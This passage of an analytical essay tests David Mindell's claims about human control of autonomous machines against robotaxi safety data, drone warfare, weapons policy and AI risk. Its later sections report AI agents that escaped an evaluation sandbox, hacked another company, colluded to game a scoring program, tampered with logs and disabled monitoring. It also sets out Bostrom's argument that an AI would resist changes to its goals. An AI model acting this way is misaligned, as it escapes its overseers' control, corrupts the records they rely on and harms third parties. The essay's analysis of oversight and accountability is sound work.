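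Mindell's view met harsher criticism on the discussion site MetaFilter. One commenter on bukvich (2015), *Google's vision of self-driving cars is wrong, says MIT professor*, called a news summary of it "divorced from reality" because people were coming to own fewer things, including cars. The comment was rude but perceptive, since Mindell had mostly discussed cars owned by the people in them, while driverless cars arrived as taxis.

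### What the crash figures show

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. According to that analysis, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse.

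The best check on these figures is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people fail to report about half of their crashes, so IIHS read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. For all crashes, the difference ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4 per cent more. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

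These results meet Mindell's challenge, because a driverless car that crashes less than people do now exists, on the kinds of road where Waymo has driven. They provide little evidence about other companies' cars, because only Waymo volunteered its mileage. They also provide little evidence about deaths, because Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, and even 270 million miles is too short a distance for a firm comparison. In Sataua's article, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from older miles may poorly predict how its current cars perform.

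The studies also don't test Mindell's own proposal. They compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, some of them drunk or drowsy, in whatever cars they had. An alert driver in a car that prevents collisions might be as safe as Waymo or safer. To find out, researchers would need to compare such drivers with robotaxis on the same streets.

### Cities, freeways and unforeseen events

In his prediction about niches, Mindell was wrong about where driverless cars would work. San Francisco and Los Angeles are very different from a college campus, and by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. He was closer to right about how much driving the cars would do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's cars drove over four million miles a week in February. That is less than a hundredth of one per cent of all driving in the United States.

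He had also told the Google audience that he had "a lot of trouble imagining" people asleep in the back while the car sped down the highway. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on the way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right.

His premise about unforeseen situations has held up better. Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Crash statistics miss some of the consequences. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports on a CNN investigation that found the cars had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

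Waymo has had the most trouble on freeways. It began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025 and suspended them the following May. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, after which Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. Waymo gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction, and in a separate incident one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It says there were no injuries or collisions.

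Three cars from one fleet entering the same closure is the sort of repeated error to expect if Mindell's third premise is right. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that the rate per mile has so far fallen and that most of the crashes were minor. While the freeway ban lasts, Waymo has returned to on-the-spot control on freeways, testing its cars there with specialists behind the wheel.

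### The people who help the cars

"It is not autonomous driving," Reimer told Sataua. He called it highly automated, with people still doing a good deal out of sight.

When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote assistant. According to Waymo, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer the cars' questions but don't watch the cars continuously, and the software can accept or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the assistants work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a team in the United States, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped car.

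This is still a handoff, but an easier one than the pilots of Air France 447 faced, because a taxi on a city street, unlike an airliner, can usually stop and wait for an answer. Remote assistants can prevent errors, but they can also introduce them. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, which the car could have rejected.

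Public officials now have some control too. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars. Companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. Firefighters and police must have access to a manual override. The state can also limit a fleet's size, speed and location, or the weather it drives in.

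Mindell said on *Episode 542* of the unSILOed Podcast in 2025 that a technology very rarely replaces a human job and does it "the same way". A robotaxi comes close to doing so, since it takes the same passengers along the same streets as a taxi driver would. On Becoming Radical's podcast episode *When Machines and People Team Up*, shortly before the conversation turned to Waymo, he said that "every robot is made by people", whose intentions go into its software and its choice of sensors. That is true of Waymo's cars, but people make those choices before the car drives, and any robotaxi would depend on them. In 2015 he had made a stronger prediction, that the person in the car would still have a part in the driving.

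Robotaxis on city streets no longer have a driver controlling them from inside the car, but people still supervise them. It is harder to say how much supervision they need, because one assistant for 43 cars could mean a question every few minutes or every few days. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer.

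## Responsibility for drones, autonomous weapons and AI agents

By Mindell's own principles, those companies ought to answer. He told the Google audience that engineers make judgements whenever they set a threshold in software, and that these judgements should be transparent so that others can find out who makes them and why.

David Mindell argued against full machine autonomy using the example of a car that entered the DARPA Grand Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles. People had to set all 1,300 parameters in the car's configuration file by hand. Mindell said that even a drive to the grocery store involves a choice between speed, fuel efficiency and safety. Somebody has to make that choice, and he thought it might as well be you "rather than somebody behind closed doors".

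This is a good way to investigate an accident, because the investigator has to look further back than the last person who touched the controls. It works less well when settings interact. An engineer may have had a sound reason for each of 1,300 settings and still not know how the car will behave with all of them together. Sometimes nobody made the judgement at all. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that designers of military machines had often divided the work between person and computer without examining what this would mean for the users. It warned that one result is failures that people then attribute to "human error".

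### Predator crews

Mindell devotes a chapter of his book to the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft that the US Air Force used in Iraq and Afghanistan to watch people and fire missiles at them. Its crews were far from the battlefield, but he found they experienced the war intensely, much as the group in Jason's control room felt present on the sea floor. A Predator could circle for hours with its camera on a single farmhouse. The crew came to know both the people they might attack and the friendly troops they were supporting. Many burned out, and the Air Force argued over whether they were warriors who deserved medals and combat pay.

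Mindell also said that Predator operators suffer post-traumatic stress disorder at about the same rate as pilots who fly in their aircraft. He named no study in the talk. The claim roughly agrees with a 2013 comparison of Air Force medical records by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber, who found no significant difference between the two groups after adjusting for factors such as age and deployments. But they counted many kinds of mental health problems and relied on diagnoses, which pilots have a reason to avoid because a diagnosis can ground them. Similar rates also don't show what causes the distress. It could come from watching people die, or from long shifts and too few staff.

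So the claim is plausible, but it only modestly supports the idea that remote crews are mentally present in the war. It doesn't support the idea that they judge well, because a crew can feel close to a farmhouse and still be wrong about who is inside.

Responsibility for a Predator strike is fairly easy to trace, since people fly the aircraft and decide to fire. Mindell's question about earlier judgements also applies to the crew's training. The Defense Science Board reported that the Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member, while the Army took three for the same position, and that no high-fidelity simulator existed for either. If a crew trained for three months makes a fatal mistake, whoever decided that three months was enough shares the responsibility.

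### The 2012 defence report

Mindell cites the board's report more often than any other. He quoted to the Google audience its statement that no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous sailors, soldiers, airmen, or Marines". The comparison is partly apt, because a soldier may act alone for hours but is still bound by orders, training and law. Unlike a machine, though, a soldier can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial for obeying one.

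According to the board, human operators supervise every autonomous system "at some level", and designers choose the limits in the software and decide how independent a vehicle can be. The board thought that alarming images of computers taking uncontrolled action were holding the military back. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012) noted that the board wanted the Pentagon to use autonomy "more aggressively". Mindell uses the same premise to argue for restraint. The premise is consistent with both positions, which suggests that it doesn't determine how much autonomy to allow.

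The board also advised the Pentagon to abandon "levels of autonomy," partly because one machine can be at several levels at once, as Program 66 arguably was. Its other reason was that such scales draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with people, a point Mindell would presumably welcome.

### Weapons that people only launch

An audience member at Google asked what would stop somebody from adding an infrared camera and a minigun to a machine like AACUS, Mindell's cargo helicopter. Mindell replied that official US policy was "we don't do that", and that a human always gave some kind of approval before a weapon was released. He guessed that the policy would become stricter, because officers who no longer steer aircraft would want to keep deciding whom to kill.

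The written policy was looser than he suggested. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the 2023 revision kept that standard. The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. C4ISRNET (2016) quotes a later Defense Science Board report as saying that the directive did not forbid lethal autonomous weapons but required a much more rigorous review before anyone developed them.

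Mindell pointed out that autonomy in weapons is old. A person aimed and released a guided missile in the 1950s, and an automatic function did the rest. He called landmines autonomous weapons "without a lot of discrimination", and noted that many people think they cross an ethical line. He sees the debate as being about where to draw that line.

Many governments and campaigners would draw the line at "meaningful human control". The British group Article 36 began to promote the phrase in about 2013, and diplomats have argued over it in United Nations talks without agreeing on a definition. Article 36 asks for predictable and transparent technology, a user with accurate information about the weapon and where it will operate, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable for the result. Mindell's "perfect five" requires much the same of a machine. An arms inspector would also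 need to ask his questions about where the people are, what they are doing, and when.

But Mindell's broader claim, that one can always find a wrapper of human control, could be used to excuse almost any weapon. Suppose soldiers launch a drone towards a town with instructions to attack any armoured vehicle it finds in the next six hours. People designed it, programmed it, chose the town and launched it, so it has a wrapper. Yet the soldiers control it only through instructions given in advance, and nobody will look at the vehicle before the drone strikes, when its crew may be trying to surrender.

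It would be more useful to ask how much can change between the last human decision and the explosion. Usually very little changes in the minute a missile takes to reach its target, but nearly everything can change before a landmine goes off, since the war may have ended and a farmer may be using the field again. Under this test, a weapon could still be acceptable even if people only decide when to launch it, provided it has a short flight, a small area and a narrow class of targets.

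Weapons also weaken Mindell's claim that people limit autonomy when lives are at stake, because the claim depends on whose lives they are. The Marines who objected to an unpredictable helicopter were the people it might have landed on, and the engineers listened to them. The people a weapon might kill by mistake have no say in its design. Danger to an army's own soldiers can also lead it to allow more autonomy. The Defense Science Board listed jamming among the threats to unmanned systems, and a drone that must wait for permission over a jammed radio link is useless. An army that is losing has a strong reason to let the drone act without permission.

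### Badly designed robots and evil ones

Mindell ended his answer about the minigun by saying that you are "a lot more likely to get killed by a poorly designed robot" than by an evil one. He had Air France 447 in mind. His claim is hard to dispute as a description of the record up to 2015, and the Defense Science Board had also linked deaths from friendly fire to the new ways in which more autonomous platforms fail.

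Mindell has said little about where more capable AI might lead. "I don't know where AI is going," he told an MIT symposium in 2024, before turning to the electricity that data centres need. On Becoming Radical's podcast he said he was prepared for a moment when robots would cross "some usability threshold" and suddenly seem to be everywhere, but that remark concerns how fast they might spread. He has made no known public statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, so any view of it attributed to him is an inference from what he has said about robots.

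Mindell's argument suggests that he would be sceptical of the danger of a machine escaping human control. In his view, machines reflect the intentions of the people who make them, and people limit a machine's autonomy when lives are at stake. The main danger would then be bad design, which engineers can find and correct.

People can worry about losing control of AI without believing in evil robots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a highly capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both would help it reach the goal. If that goal differed from what its makers wanted, it would also have a reason to stop them from changing it. In Mindell's terms, this is a poorly designed robot. In his account, engineers learn from the first failure and build a better machine, but Bostrom feared that a sufficiently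 capable system would prevent them from doing so.

The premise about human intentions was truer of the Grand Challenge car than it is of a modern AI model. A person typed in each of the car's 1,300 parameters. A large language model has billions, and a training procedure sets them by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the scores of the model's outputs. Nobody chose the individual values, so nobody can explain why a particular one is what it is. People do choose the training data, the behaviour they reward and the computers the model may use, and Mindell's question about who decided, and why, applies to those choices. But a model can learn to earn the reward in a way that nobody intended.

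Mindell's own criticism of full autonomy supports the same conclusion. He told IEEE Spectrum that full autonomy amounts to assuming that engineers have completely understood the task and the environment before the trip begins. Engineers don't completely understand a trained model either, which is a further reason for caution.

People can rein in autonomy only if they notice a problem in time to act and can repair or survive the harm. Mindell's examples mostly met those conditions. Kinsey's crew could see their vehicle wandering southwest, even if they couldn't tell why. The Air France crash killed everyone aboard, but the industry could study it and change other aircraft. None of these machines did anything to hide its failures, so forty years of experience with them is poor evidence about a machine that might.

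### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 tested these premises. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, in a supposedly isolated environment. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents got out and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

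The research organisations METR and Redwood Research sent people to investigate. One investigator, Greenblatt (2026), writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate environments were involved. Within four hours, they found a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

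Nobody at OpenAI intended this. A defender of Mindell could reply that the fault was in the design, because people built a test that rewarded high scores and the agents pursued them. That is a fair description, but people also lost control of the agents for several days, and the two explanations are compatible.

The tampering matters more for Mindell's case than the break-in does, because logs are one of the main ways people find out what a machine has done. The agents had reason to alter them even without malice, since a false record made their task easier to finish. The incident is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were pursuing a test result rather than power, and people stopped them.

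As Mindell expected, people then reined in autonomy. In August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The break-in was one reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another, early evidence that the company's next model might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In September a research model still gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again until 1 October. Under the stricter arrangement that followed, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, frontier training runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

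This is a serious form of supervision. But people stepped in after the break-in, and their first repairs failed. Thirty-five seconds is a short delay only if someone gives the order promptly, which depends on the monitoring. According to Boone, California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

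If that finding holds, it reverses the lesson Mindell took from Apollo, where a better computer gave the crew finer control. It also limits how far aviation's safety record can reassure anyone about AI. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it wants to make structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before training continues, as other safety-critical industries do. It calls this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

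### Being accountable and being in control

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He added that those who create and operate the machines must accept responsibility. Mindell's account of embedded judgement leads to the same conclusion. OpenAI's staff chose the test, the reward and the containment, and a court can ask who made each choice and why.

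Bonta alleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and to make the company give up any profits from them. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit seems to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a weak defence against blame, because a risk that everyone has identified is easier to foresee. More worryingly, it implies that no laboratory has yet brought the risk under control.

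Being accountable for a system means having to answer for what it does, and perhaps pay compensation. Being able to control it means being able to predict its behaviour well enough, notice when it goes wrong and stop it in time. An army is accountable for a minefield it laid thirty years ago, even though it can't control the mines. Likewise, OpenAI could have foreseen that a badly contained agent might get out, even if it couldn't have predicted how.

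Mindell's argument is strong on accountability. The people who build a machine and choose to run it remain responsible for what it does, even if it was trained or acts autonomously. Being responsible for a machine does not mean they can control it. Accountability helps indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for a break-in by its AI agent has a reason to spend more on containment. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so the threat of one protects people best against harms that a court can still remedy.
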